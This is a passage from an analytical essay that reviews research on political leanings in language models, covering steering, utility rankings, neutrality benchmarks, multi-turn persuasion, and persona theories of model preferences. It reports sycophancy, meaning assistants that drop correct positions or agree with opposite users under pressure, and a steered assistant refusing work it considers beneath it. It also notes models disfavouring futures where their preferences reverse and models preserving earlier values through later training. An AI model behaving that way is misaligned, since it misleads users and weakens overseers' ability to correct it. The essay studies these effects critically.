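The early figure may have little to do with politics, though. It comes from the method that was worst at telling left from right, and at layer 8 the model may mostly be representing the wording of the statements. Probes for separate dimensions stayed accurate on new kinds of text, while a probe for a single left–right axis got worse. This result is more practical, since it suggests that a single axis may work well on tweets from Congress, where members mostly follow party lines, but poorly on a voter who wants high taxes and strict policing.

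Hu and colleagues could also steer models along these directions. Pushing Mistral 7B to the left on economics made it more critical of inherited wealth, and pushing it to the right made it more supportive. In another test, they looked at the model's most likely next word at each layer as it judged the claim that governments should tax the rich to help the poor. Under a right-wing push, the most likely word was "negative" until the last two layers, where "subject" replaced it, probably as the start of "subjective". So a push can change the model's internal state without a matching change in its answer.

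Some researchers hope to use steering to make models more neutral. *Steering Towards Fairness* (Nadeem, Dras and Naseem, 2025) reports that it reduced political lean by about 50% on social questions and by at most about 30% on economic ones in two models with 7 billion weights. But the paper measured lean largely by counting words, treating "equality" as progressive and "free market" as right-leaning. An attack on the free market would count as right-wing, so the result is weak evidence that the models became more balanced.

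Most of this work uses American categories, though Nourji (2026) extended the search for political directions from Congress to the European Parliament, where parties don't divide neatly into two sides. The models studied are also small, because the largest commercial ones don't have public weights, so GPT or Claude may represent politics differently.

### Recognising a side and taking one

Representing partisanship helps a language model predict text, because the words that follow "Medicare for All would be" depend on whether the writer is a Democrat or a Republican. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) describes models as mapping a context, including demographic details, to plausible beliefs and choices, and uses this ability to reconstruct how people vote.

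Such a structure would explain why small inputs have wide effects. If a model already has a general variable for the speaker's politics, a prompt or a hundred training examples can change its answers on many topics by shifting that variable, rather than changing its position on each issue separately. This is the most natural reading of the results, but none of these studies tested whether prompts and fine-tuning shift the same variable. One test would be to fine-tune a model on right-leaning economics, remove a political axis found from unrelated text such as the tweets, and see whether its answers on criminal justice moved back.

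None of this shows that the model holds a political view. It would need the same structure to recognise partisanship in other people's writing, which a political scientist can do without belonging to either party. Steering doesn't show it either. Pushing a model along a direction for French might make it write in French, but that wouldn't show that it already preferred French.

Even a model's position on the axis is hard to interpret as a view. In Tam's comparison, the Instruct model's average score was on the Republican side, although its answers were balanced. About two thirds of that score was a constant from the congressional tweets. Most of the rest came from a feature for formal, structured writing, which happened to be more common in Republican tweets.

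People presumably use much of the same knowledge to recognise a conservative argument and to make one, and they still have opinions, so a model that does this could have them too. How the model connects political categories with approval might be a better sign that it takes a side. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) measured where 9,493 common words fell on a liberal–conservative axis and on a good–bad axis in Llama 3.1 8B. With no system prompt, the two positions were almost uncorrelated (0.02). When the prompt told the model to respond as a liberal Democrat, words nearer "liberal" were also nearer "good", with a correlation of 0.75. Under a conservative Republican persona, the link was about as strong (0.79), but words nearer "conservative" were nearer "good". Seven other models changed in similar ways.

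A persona therefore changes more than the model's choice of words. Kozlowski and colleagues also trained probes on uncontroversial statements to detect truth. When the model had a persona, the probes' ratings of contested claims were politically slanted. This complicates Sturgeon and colleagues' finding that role-play hardly changed what a model represented as true. The results may differ because Kozlowski and colleagues tested claims that Americans still dispute, such as those about election fraud, while Sturgeon and colleagues tested claims that hardly anyone still defends, such as the existence of the aether.

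By this measure, Llama without a persona distinguishes liberal from conservative but leans toward neither. But when Zhang and colleagues asked the original Llama 3.1 8B for "a leaning perspective", its answers leaned left on all six topics.

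## What resists change

Llama leaned left on all six topics, which suggests that something in a model stays fairly constant across questions. This might also be why Grok's answers on social issues moved left against xAI's wishes. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) looked for this constant part by testing whether a model's choices fit into one consistent ranking.

### Fitting a ranking to a model's choices

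The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, including a 10% fall in global poverty, a national carbon tax in the United States and the gift of a kayak. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which state of the world each model would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers into a percentage, so a model that always picks the first option counts as indifferent.

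They then looked for numbers that would reproduce the percentages. Each outcome gets an average utility μ and a spread σ, which allows for wavering. The predicted chance that the model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ[(μ of x − μ of y) ÷ √(σ² of x + σ² of y)]

where Φ turns a gap of 0 into 50%, a gap of 0.5 into 69% and a gap of 1 into 84%.

Suppose that a model picks the fall in poverty over the carbon tax 84% of the time, and the carbon tax over the kayak 69% of the time. For simplicity, let the spreads make the denominator 1. The first gap in utility is then 1 and the second is 0.5, so the kayak can have a utility of 0, the tax 0.5 and the fall in poverty 1.5. With these utilities, the model should pick the fall in poverty over the kayak 93% of the time. If it does, the three numbers summarise all its choices. If it usually picks the kayak instead, its preferences are circular and no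 set of utilities will fit them.

Larger models' preferences fitted a utility ranking better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. When these models could answer freely, on questions such as which painting they would save from a fire, they named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues repeated the exercise with 150 American policy proposals and compared the models with more than 30 politicians and party averages. Most models clustered together on the left. Llama 3.3 70B simulated the politicians' choices, so the distances between models and politicians depend on how accurately it simulated them, but the clustering of the models does not. That clustering fits a wider pattern in which models' utilities became more alike as the models got larger. The researchers suspect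 that overlapping pre-training data is the cause.

A coherent ranking can still change, though. A model playing a Marxist might rank the same 500 outcomes just as consistently but in a different order. Trhlik and colleagues later found that when the task changed, the order mostly stayed the same but the exchange rates between outcomes changed.

### Rewriting the ranking

The same paper shows that training can replace much of a model's ranking. Mazeika and colleagues used language models to simulate a citizens' assembly, a group of people chosen by lot to represent the public and deliberate on a contested question. They based the simulated citizens on profiles sampled from US census data, collected their choices between pairs of outcomes, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to reproduce the proportions choosing each outcome.

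Training raised the model's agreement with the assembly's majority from 73.2% to 90.6% of test choices, removing about two thirds of the disagreements. It also moved the model away from the left-wing cluster on the map of politicians and models. In free answers, the model followed its utilities 30.0% of the time, down from 36.6%, which suggests that the training changed its preferences without making its behaviour much less consistent.

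This is good evidence that having fairly coherent values doesn't protect a model from retraining. It is weaker evidence about the most coherent models, because the experiment used a small model, and coherence rises with model size. The assembly also consisted of language models, which may have started out closer to Llama than real citizens would be.

Larger models gave lower utility to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed, but Mazeika and colleagues note that this doesn't show models actively resisting such changes. Other researchers have found that a model can preserve earlier values through later training. Those values concerned harmful requests, however, and training on a few hundred slanted answers has been enough to shift political values, so I don't expect a model's politics to be preserved much in this way.

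### Training a model to be neutral

Developers do try to make one political trait stable, a chatbot's tendency to give balanced answers even to slanted questions.

OpenAI tests this with about 500 prompts, made up of five versions of a question on each of 100 topics. The versions are neutral, mildly liberal, mildly conservative, emotionally charged liberal and emotionally charged conservative. One neutral question is what role the Mexican border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. In the charged liberal version, the user asks why the country funds "racist border militarization" while children die. In the charged conservative version, the user says the country is being invaded and asks why it doesn't use the military.

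Across OpenAI's models, charged liberal prompts made answers less objective than charged conservative prompts did, possibly because liberal prompts add to the models' existing liberal lean while conservative prompts work against it. Stray and colleagues provide some independent support for the broader finding that charged questions are harder. Their human raters approved less of answers to charged prompts than to neutral prompts on the same issues.

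OpenAI reported that GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of its earlier models, and that under 0.01% of ordinary ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because most questions to ChatGPT aren't about politics. The evaluation also left out answers that depend on web search. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) repeated the aim of keeping ChatGPT "objective by default, with the user in control", but gave no new scores.

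Anthropic trains neutrality more directly. It writes descriptions of the character it wants and rewards Claude for answers that fit them. In one description, published in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Claude tries to answer so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. The system prompt on Claude.ai also instructs Claude to be even-handed.

To test the result, Anthropic gives a model two requests on the same topic from opposite sides, such as one about Democratic healthcare policy and one about Republican healthcare policy. A grader checks whether both answers are equally helpful, detailed and well supported. A model that writes three paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other scores badly. The 2025 test used 1,350 pairs across 150 topics:

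| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) reported scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These scores are so close to the maximum that the test is no longer much use for comparing the neutrality of leading models.

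OpenAI and Anthropic both grade their own models with graders they built. OpenAI used GPT-5 itself, and Anthropic's 2025 test used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic has done more to address this. It published its prompts and method, and found that GPT-5 agreed with Claude's even-handedness grades 92% of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time. According to Anthropic, the two graders' results differed most for Llama 4, so that model's low score is the least certain.

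I think the choice of what to measure matters more than the choice of grader. A model can write equally good essays for both parties and still favour one when asked for its opinion. The set-up matters too. Anthropic gave Claude a system prompt with instructions to be even-handed, but gave GPT-5 and Gemini no system prompt. The comparison may therefore overstate Claude's neutrality relative to the other models, and it doesn't show how much of that neutrality would remain if an operator removed the prompt.

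Companies also have a commercial reason to score well. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic published its results as the Trump administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI". Under the president's executive order of July 2025, federal agencies may buy only language models that are truthful and act as "neutral, nonpartisan" tools. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user requests or can readily see those judgements. The order therefore allows a partisan persona that a user has requested, but is less clear about what a developer must do if its model picked up a political lean by accident.

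### Pressing a model over many turns

The companies' neutrality tests mostly check one answer to one prompt, but users argue back, and even mild pushback changes many answers. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked nine models about 24 issues, most of them international disputes such as who owns Crimea. They asked each question directly, with an argument for the other side, with arguments for both sides, with the wording reversed, and in the languages of the countries involved.

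In 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue, none of these changes altered the model's stance. Grok-3-mini changed its stance on 5 issues and Mistral 7B on 19. Every model kept two stances under every method: that Palestinians are oppressed, and that four Arab states were wrong to blockade Qatar. But the arguments were only a sentence long, and Alali and colleagues recorded only which side a model took, so a model could have become much less sure of its stance and still counted as stable.

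*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) applied pressure through role-play. Eight models went through 20 scenarios, such as a dispute over forming a union at work. Each scenario had four stages and ended in a decision. Three judge models scored the answers from −100 (right) to +100 (left). The average model moved by only 0.61 points between the first stage and the last, and no model moved by more than 8.5. The models committed themselves much more strongly in role-play than when asked a direct question, scoring 4.47 out of 5 for commitment compared with 3.08.

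The result suggests that models lean much the same way when they have to commit themselves. It doesn't show that they can resist pressure from an opponent, because the scenarios pushed them to choose without consistently pushing them towards one side. An average over 20 scenarios can also hide shifts in opposite directions.

*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) found that the user's approach made a great difference. Claude Opus 4.6 played a user who talked to 13 assistants for five turns, in Brazilian Portuguese, about 38 topics ranging from abortion to whether the earth is round. In some conversations the user kept asking for the assistant's opinion, while in others the user argued for one side and never asked. The researchers called an assistant *sycophantic* on a topic if it ended up agreeing both with a user who supported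 the claim and with one who opposed it.

The median assistant was sycophantic on 50% of topics when the user asked for its opinion and on 79% when the user argued. In a sample of 289 conversations, only 31.5% of assistants' verdicts stayed the same from the first turn to the fifth. Most often, the assistant began neutral and then took a side.

Nogueira and colleagues also compared topics on which an assistant had stayed neutral when the user favoured neither side with topics on which it had taken a side anyway. The table shows how often three simulated users won the assistant over on each kind of topic.

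| Model playing the user | Assistant had been neutral | Assistant had held the opposite view |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84% | 71% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81% | 59% |
| Sabiazinho-4 | 77% | 59% |

Having an existing opinion seems to make a model somewhat harder to sway, especially for a weaker user. However, much of this effect may come from Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2, which gave up their views only 6% to 27% of the time. If these three supplied a proportionate share of the cases in the last column, the other ten must have given way to the strongest user about 84% to 91% of the time. Resistance would then depend more on which model is answering than on whether it already has an opinion.

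The work comes from Maritaca AI, which makes two of the assistants tested, though neither did especially well. Single verdicts are also noisy, since those from two identical runs matched only 79% of the time. The overall difference between models is too large for noise to explain, and it suggests that training can make a model much harder to persuade.

A model can keep some of its political lean even when pressure moves it. For *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) ran about 150,000 five-turn conversations with four open models from the Qwen and Llama families. In one version, left-wing and right-wing users defended the same position for different reasons. For example, both might oppose a tax increase, the left-wing user because it burdens workers and the right-wing user because the state is overreaching.

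Over the five turns, the models' acceptance of arguments for progressive positions rose from 40% to 68%, and their acceptance of arguments for conservative ones rose from 7% to 27%. Persistence therefore worked in both directions without closing the gap. The user's reasons mattered as well as the position, as the acceptance rates on the last turn show:

| Position defended | Left-wing user | Radical-right user |
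|---|---|---|
| Progressive | 80% | 46% |
| Conservative | 37% | 11% |

A left-wing argument for a conservative policy was over three times as effective with the models as a radical-right argument for it. The models were probably responding to the kind of reason given, since that was what differed between the arguments. The pattern also appeared when two users argued against each other in the same conversation, so the models can't simply have been agreeing with whoever was speaking.

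Elbouanani and colleagues then tried to change the pattern by fine-tuning separate copies of two Qwen models on the Wikipedia and Grokipedia versions of the same 52,304 articles. Grokipedia is xAI's AI-written encyclopedia. After training on Wikipedia, Qwen3-8B was 13.1 percentage points more likely to accept a left-wing user's argument than a right-wing user's. After training on Grokipedia, it was 1.2 points less likely. In the larger Qwen3-32B, the gap fell from 8.6 points to 0.1.

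The articles in the two encyclopedias covered the same subjects, so the difference must come from how they were written. Changing the encyclopedia removed a preference that five turns of argument had failed to remove. The larger model shifted less in absolute terms, but its gap had been smaller to begin with and also disappeared.

Five turns may also be too short a test. *SPINE* (2026) had a persistent but mistaken user press seven models for up to 25 turns, and the models kept abandoning correct positions well after the fifth. Emotional appeals were most strongly linked to giving way. Models whose reasoning the researchers could read often conceded while their reasoning still contained the correct position. The questions weren't political, but a chatbot that finally agrees with a user about immigration may likewise have changed only what it tells that user.

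### Is neutrality a disposition?

A chatbot's refusal to take sides is a political disposition, even though it doesn't lean left or right. Unlike a calculator, a chatbot can produce opinions on issues such as abortion, and it does so only in some circumstances.

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* reports on 7,500 conversations with six systems, in which scripted users revealed their politics in small talk, asked a question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. As a control, some users asked whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and every system went along with the user. The systems could therefore take sides, and their silence on other subjects reflected how their developers had built them.

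On abortion, GPT took each user's side, Google's Gemma refused everyone, and Claude gave an answer to 35% of strongly conservative users but to almost nobody else. On climate change and Nazism, where neutrality would be odd, five of the six systems held the same position whoever was asking. Gemma's refusal on abortion is as consistent as any partisan lean and, like partisan leans, depends on the topic. I would call it a disposition in its own right, though one about whether to take a side rather than which side to take.

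Tam found a partisan axis in the post-trained Llama, even though its summaries were balanced. This suggests that a neutral model may still have political tendencies. But it is a poor reason to dismiss neutrality as a cover for an underlying lean, or to treat it as less real than partisanship, because a model fine-tuned to be conservative can presumably still write liberal text.

A chatbot's neutrality is easy to change. Anthropic says in a footnote that businesses using its API needn't follow its standards and can configure Claude to reflect their own values. Harrison reports that prompts can also make many models more neutral, and that more users trust the neutral stance. Training can remove neutrality unintentionally, as Terry's fine-tuning on sports teams may have done.

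It is hard to say whether neutrality is easier to change than a partisan lean. The assistants in Nogueira and colleagues' study shifted more often when they had started neutral, but the models that resisted change make that comparison unreliable. The generic examples that Graham and colleagues mixed into their training data seemed to pull GPT-4.1 back towards its existing lean, so ordinary training data does not necessarily return a model to the centre.

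In a fairer test, researchers would train three copies of one model, one to give left-wing answers, one right-wing and one neutral, until all three were equally reliable. They could then train each copy towards each of the other two positions and count how many examples it took. They would need to use the same questions throughout, because a model may lose its neutrality on taxes long before it loses it on abortion.

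## Whose preference it would be: the weights, the assistant character or the conversation

Suppose researchers train a neutral chatbot until it gives conservative answers. Whether this changes the model's mind depends on what "the model" means. It could mean the weights, which can produce many characters; the assistant character, which post-training makes the default; or a single conversation.

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, ascribes "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" to chatbots, which leaves open whether they have genuine minds. A political preference could be a quasi-desire, but we would still need to determine whether it belongs to the weights, the assistant character or the conversation.

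### The weights

If a political preference belongs to the weights, a persona instruction changes which character is speaking but not the preference. Fine-tuning then changes the model's own preference, or replaces the model with a different one if it alters enough of the weights.

Attributing the preference to the weights fits the habit of calling GPT or Claude left-leaning, but it is hard to find one preference that the weights have. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a language model as a simulator that can play an endless range of characters. They argue that the simulator has no beliefs or goals of its own, though a character can appear to have them, and that it has no "true authentic voice" for a clever prompt to bring out.

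They illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, then tries to guess it. A human player would choose an object at the start, but the chatbot just gives answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the user gives up, it names an object that fits those answers. If the user regenerates that reply, it may name a different object that also fits, which couldn't happen if it had chosen one at the start. (A model that writes hidden notes before answering can avoid this by recording its choice.) Characters work the same way. A reply in favour of higher taxes makes a progressive speaker more likely in the next reply, even if the model hadn't settled on a character beforehand.

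However, Shanahan and colleagues were describing base models. Post-training makes the weights of a finished chatbot much more likely to produce one character than the rest. A fixed rule for all contexts could also belong to the weights, but it would apply to Marxist and free-market personas alike, so it is hard to call a political preference.

### The assistant character

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend the speaker explanation of fine-tuning to all of post-training. In their view, post-training selects and refines one character, the Assistant. They think it makes sense to discuss the Assistant's beliefs and goals, much as readers discuss what Hamlet wants without assuming Shakespeare wanted it too.

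If the preference is the Assistant's, telling a chatbot to answer as a conservative economist changes the speaker. The Assistant's view of taxes stays the same, just as a columnist's does when the newspaper prints somebody else's column. Fine-tuning is harder to classify, because it could change the Assistant's mind about taxes and leave the rest of the character intact, or it could replace the Assistant with a different default character. On the speaker explanation, training on free-market answers looks more like replacement, because it makes another speaker more probable without giving the Assistant reasons to reconsider.

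A persona instruction might also leave the Assistant in place, playing a part. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) distinguishes shallow roles from deeper personas, which are stable sets of values and traits that reappear in unrelated contexts. It cites an experiment with Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. An assistant playing him still refuses harmful requests, but a model that has taken on the character more deeply does not.

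Sturgeon and colleagues found a similar difference with their truth probe. They scaled its scores so that a typical false statement gets 0 and a typical true one gets 1. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on a historical figure's answers raised the scores of that figure's false beliefs by only 0.05. Emergent misalignment raised the scores of falsehoods about historical atrocities and their perpetrators by 0.28.

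Beckmann and Butlin see partial evidence for three deep personas: the Assistant, the "evil" persona of emergent misalignment, and "Aura", a character that claims to be conscious and that some users encounter in long conversations. Their list includes no conservative or liberal persona, so a partisan prompt may well produce a role that the Assistant is playing. But Kozlowski and colleagues found that partisan personas changed which words Llama associated with "good" as well as what it wrote, which points the other way.

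### The conversation

Chalmers thinks that when we use a chatbot, we talk to a virtual entity bound to a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin explain that hardware is a poor candidate because one conversation can pass through servers in several cities, and one chip can process many conversations at once. Chalmers instead chooses the *thread*, a chain of processing held together by the conversation's memory. He draws parallels with *Severance*, a television series about office workers who have separate memories at work and at home. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) objects that his account concentrates on mechanics and neglects experience. That seems a fair complaint about an account of minds, but the mechanics are a reasonable place to start when looking for the owner of a preference.

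If the preference belongs to the conversation, an operator who changes the system prompt and starts again creates a new owner with different politics rather than changing an existing owner's mind. Fine-tuning has the same effect on a larger scale, because every later conversation runs on the new weights. On this view, the clearest change of mind happens when a user argues a chatbot out of its view over several turns, which leaves the weights unchanged.

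A service can also switch models halfway through a conversation. Chalmers thinks the thread continues, so if a conservative model takes over from a liberal one, the same entity has changed its politics. Beckmann and Butlin think one mind has replaced another. As a model reads and writes, it stores numbers for each word and uses them to produce later words. These numbers contain information that the transcript doesn't. When Claude wrote a rhyming couplet, for example, it had represented the final word, "rabbit", before it began the second line. A different model can't use the stored numbers, so it has to reread the transcript and build its own, and it may plan a different rhyme.

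Beckmann and Butlin also tested whether these stored numbers help to maintain a character. They gave Qwen3-32B a conversation in which it had drifted into the character Aura, then edited the numbers stored for its earlier replies without changing the text. Before the edit, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times they asked who it was. Afterwards, it called itself a "language model" all ten times. The experiment is small and preliminary, but it suggests that a conversation can carry a character forward in a form that is not visible in the transcript.

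A conversation's preferences end with it, so they can't explain why the same lean turns up in millions of conversations. The explanation has to come from the weights or the character. Beckmann and Butlin's *model-persona view* combines the two. It defines a mind as the set of mechanisms in a model that produce its behaviour when it adopts a particular persona, so every conversation with the same model's Assistant involves the same mind. On this view, a user who lost their account and coaxed Aura back in a new conversation would have found the same Aura again.

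This fits the way people talk about Claude's politics. But the conversations share no memories, so the same mind could support a tax in one conversation and oppose it in another. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to a person whose experiences lead them to hold different beliefs at different times. The comparison is only partly reassuring, since a person can usually remember the earlier belief and explain why it changed.

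### A preference vector that follows the persona

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, investigated whether a model's personas share any internal machinery for preferring one thing to another. They studied revealed preferences, which researchers infer from what a model picks rather than from what it says about itself:

1. They assembled 6,000 tasks, including maths problems, ordinary chatbot requests and requests for help with harmful acts. They offered a model two tasks at a time and had it choose which to complete.
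2. They calculated a utility for each task from these choices, as Mazeika and colleagues had done for outcomes.
3. They recorded the model's activations at the end of each task's text and trained a linear probe on 4,000 of the tasks to predict the utilities.

They call the probe's direction the *preference vector*. The table shows the main results for the two models.

| Test | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen-3.5-122B |
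|---|---|---|
| Correlation between predicted and actual utility, new tasks | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| The same, on topics left out of training | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Harmful and benign tasks under an evil persona | Order reverses | Gap narrows without reversing |
| Political statements under partisan personas | Lopsided effect | Order reverses |
| Steering changes which task the model picks | Yes | No |

A probe could predict utilities fairly well just by learning which subjects the model usually picks. To check this, Gilg and colleagues trained a second probe on the output of a separate model that represents the content of a text, and it predicted the utilities less accurately. The preference vector's scores also changed when they kept the task the same and changed the preference. After an instruction such as "you adore cheese", the changes in its scores for tasks about cheese closely matched the changes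 in the model's choices.

The evil persona was a more demanding test. Gilg and colleagues paired 500 harmful requests with harmless versions on the same topics and filled in an answer to each. With no persona, the harmless versions scored 4.52 points higher on average on Gemma's preference vector. When the researchers prompted the model to be Damien Kross, a man who enjoys cruelty, the harmful versions scored 1.15 points higher. The text-only probe gave the harmless versions higher scores both times, though by less under the evil persona, so the words of the conversation don't easily explain the reversal.

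In an appendix, the researchers repeated the test with politics. They turned survey questions from OpinionQA into first-person political statements and inserted them as the model's own answers. They prompted the model to play either a progressive Democrat or a conservative Republican. On Qwen, switching the party reversed which side's statements scored higher on the vector. On Gemma, the effect was large with the Democratic persona and close to zero with the Republican one.

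The political result is less convincing than the one about harm. The text-only probe distinguished the two sides' statements about as well as the preference vector did, so the vector may have been responding partly to the statements' content rather than to whether the persona approved of them. The experiment is still the closest thing to a direct test of whether a model's political persona changes what the model internally scores as good, and on Qwen it did.

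Gilg and colleagues then tested how much machinery different personas share in Gemma, using the Assistant and six prompted personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and the evil one. If the vector tracked only what the Assistant likes, it should predict another persona's choices no better than the Assistant's own ranking does. That ranking correlated at −0.15 with the evil persona's actual utilities, while the vector's predictions correlated at +0.24. Probes trained on the other personas showed the same advantage in every pairing. But the average correlation across personas was only about 0.44, so they share only part of their machinery.

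Steering showed that the vector also affects choices. The researchers added it to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. The Assistant chose a task about 1% of the time when they subtracted the vector for that task and about 99% of the time when they added it. For the six other personas, the average rose from about 5% to 95%. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

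Pushing towards a harmless task made the evil persona choose it, against the prompt, which suggests that the vector does more than make a model follow its persona prompt closely. When the researchers pushed along the vector throughout an open-ended conversation, the evil persona became more evil and the Assistant turned down work it considered beneath it. The same direction therefore seems to promote whatever counts as desirable for the character that is speaking.

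### One hidden agent behind every persona?

The personas' shared machinery might suggest that a single hidden agent plays all of them. AI researchers often picture this agent as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, behind a friendly mask. If they are right, a chatbot's balanced summaries and its partisan personas are both performances, and its real politics, if it has any, are those of the hidden agent.

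Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, contrast this with other possibilities. At the opposite extreme, the model resembles an operating system that runs characters and has no goals of its own. In between, training might produce a *router*, a simple mechanism that selects which character answers. A router trained to please people could give liberal users a liberal character and conservative users a conservative one, without either character trying to please anyone. This could explain why GPT took each user's side on abortion. The only preference outside the characters would then be for approval, which isn't a political preference.

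An experiment by Marks and colleagues poses a problem for the operating-system view. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message, rather than reply to it, from just before the message revealed the result of a coin flip. Heads meant that Claude would calculate the odds of a dice roll, and tails meant that it would help to poison a city's water supply. Claude wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Other pairs of liked and disliked tasks gave a similar pattern, but the base model typically gave each side about a 50% chance.

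The Assistant's preferences can affect text that the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing. This could be because a hidden agent has similar preferences, or because post-training spreads some of the Assistant's traits to everything the model writes. Other behaviour is evidence against a hidden agent with strong goals. For example, when Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as part of a computer file, much as a base model would. They remain unsure which view is right.

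Gilg and colleagues looked for a more specific kind of hidden agent, one with the Assistant's preferences beneath every persona. They trained a probe on one persona, applied it to a second, and examined the part of its predictions that the second persona's utilities didn't explain. On average, this remainder correlated at 0.67 with the first persona's preferences and at 0.29 with the Assistant's. After they also accounted for the first persona, the remainder resembled the mathematician's preferences slightly more than the Assistant's, and it resembled Aura's and the strategist's about as much as the Assistant's.

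This is reasonable evidence that the evil persona is not the Assistant in disguise. It is weaker evidence against a shoggoth, whose goals needn't resemble those of any of the seven characters compared. The test would also miss an actor whose private preferences never affect its performance. But political preferences that never affect what the chatbot writes or chooses can't explain the lean that researchers measure, and the question here is whose preference that lean reflects.

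### Where this leaves the three candidates

Gilg and colleagues found that personas share machinery in the weights, but they found no preference that holds across personas. The weights seem to supply a way of ranking tasks, while the persona determines which tasks rank highest. That makes it harder to say that the weights themselves prefer one side in politics, except in the sense that they produce a left-leaning or neutral character when nobody asks for another.

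The assistant character is a stronger candidate for the preference's owner, because the vector's scores changed when the persona did. This supports Beckmann and Butlin's case for treating personas as possible owners, although both also worked on the study, so the theory and the evidence are not independent. However, the Assistant had no special status in the model's internal workings, so if its preferences count as its own, those of a well-established conservative persona might too. The Assistant's preferences may also vary, since Trhlik and colleagues found that rankings changed with the task even without an assigned persona.

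The study gives mixed evidence on whether the preference belongs to the conversation. The vector reads activations, which exist only while a model is processing text, so any preference it detects is active in a particular conversation. But the researchers had to pool choices from thousands of separate prompts to calculate the utilities, because no single conversation included enough choices to reveal such a ranking. A probe trained on one set of runs also predicted the results of another. The researchers were therefore measuring something that many conversations had in common.

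These conclusions depend heavily on one model. The comparison of prompted personas and the successful steering both come from Gemma, and the same steering methods failed on the larger Qwen. Gilg and colleagues suggest that a smaller model may have to use the same internal representations for different personas' preferences, while a larger one can represent them separately. They also found several unrelated directions that predict preferences, so the vector isn't the single place where a model represents them.

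Fine-tuned characters gave conflicting results. On Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on the ordinary model predicted the choices of all 11 fine-tuned characters better than the comparison based on similar preferences did. But when the researchers fine-tuned Qwen into a sadist, the Assistant's probe couldn't predict the sadist's choices (a correlation of −0.10), and the sadist's probe couldn't predict the Assistant's (+0.05). This fine-tuning may have built new machinery where a prompt would have reused the old, which would look more like replacement than a change of mind. Or Qwen's personas may share little machinery to begin with. The researchers can't tell which explanation is right, because they didn't run the full comparison of prompted personas on Qwen.

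Finally, nearly all the choices were between tasks, and choosing a task is different from favouring a policy. A model might pick "write a speech in favour of a tax cut" because it prefers speechwriting to arithmetic. The political appendix comes closer to testing policy preferences, but there the researchers only scored statements they had attributed to the model. They neither had the model choose between policies nor tested whether steering could change its choice.

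## Does being easy to rewrite stop a preference from being one's own?

Even if the assistant character is the right sort of thing to have political preferences, a sceptic can still deny that its politics belong to it, because other people can change them so easily. The argument goes:

1. A preference is someone's own only if it withstands other people's attempts to rewrite it.
2. A chatbot's political preferences don't withstand such attempts.
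3. So a chatbot's political preferences are not its own.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the evidence about chatbots is fairly strong, although some models change their answers much less than others when a user argues with them. The claim that one's own preferences withstand rewriting is more doubtful. People's respect for convictions that survive pressure gives it some support. But philosophers have mostly explained ownership instead by how stable a desire is, whether the person endorses it, how it came about, or how it fits with the rest of what they think and do.

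An operator could add a line to a chatbot's system prompt telling it that it is a free-market conservative, then delete the line a week later. A developer could instead fine-tune the chatbot on 200 right-leaning economics answers, as Graham and colleagues did with GPT-4.1. While the line is in place, both chatbots would argue for lower taxes. We can assume for the sake of argument that they can have preferences, at least in the thin sense of Chalmers's quasi-desires.

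Ownership is also different from freedom. *Desires and Beliefs* (2014) distinguishes the desires that are our own from those that should be our own if we are to be free and autonomous. Someone raised in a strict sect may have a desire to obey its elders that is their own, even though they had little freedom in acquiring it. So showing that a chatbot didn't freely choose its politics isn't enough to show that they aren't its own.

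### Stability over time and situations

On the simplest account, a preference is someone's own if it persists over time and across settings. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) raise a related doubt about people when they ask in what sense an attitude can be real if its holder doesn't notice, moments later, that someone has reversed it.

The system-prompt change fails this test because the political lean disappears once someone deletes the line that caused it. The fine-tune does much better, since its effect carries over to new conversations and other subjects.

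The stability account comes closest to the sceptic's premise, but a preference can be stable and still be easy to rewrite. A stable preference recurs across ordinary situations. To withstand rewriting, it would also have to survive someone intervening directly to change it, which most human preferences have never faced. A woman who has voted for the same party for forty years has a stable preference, even if a stroke could end it tomorrow.

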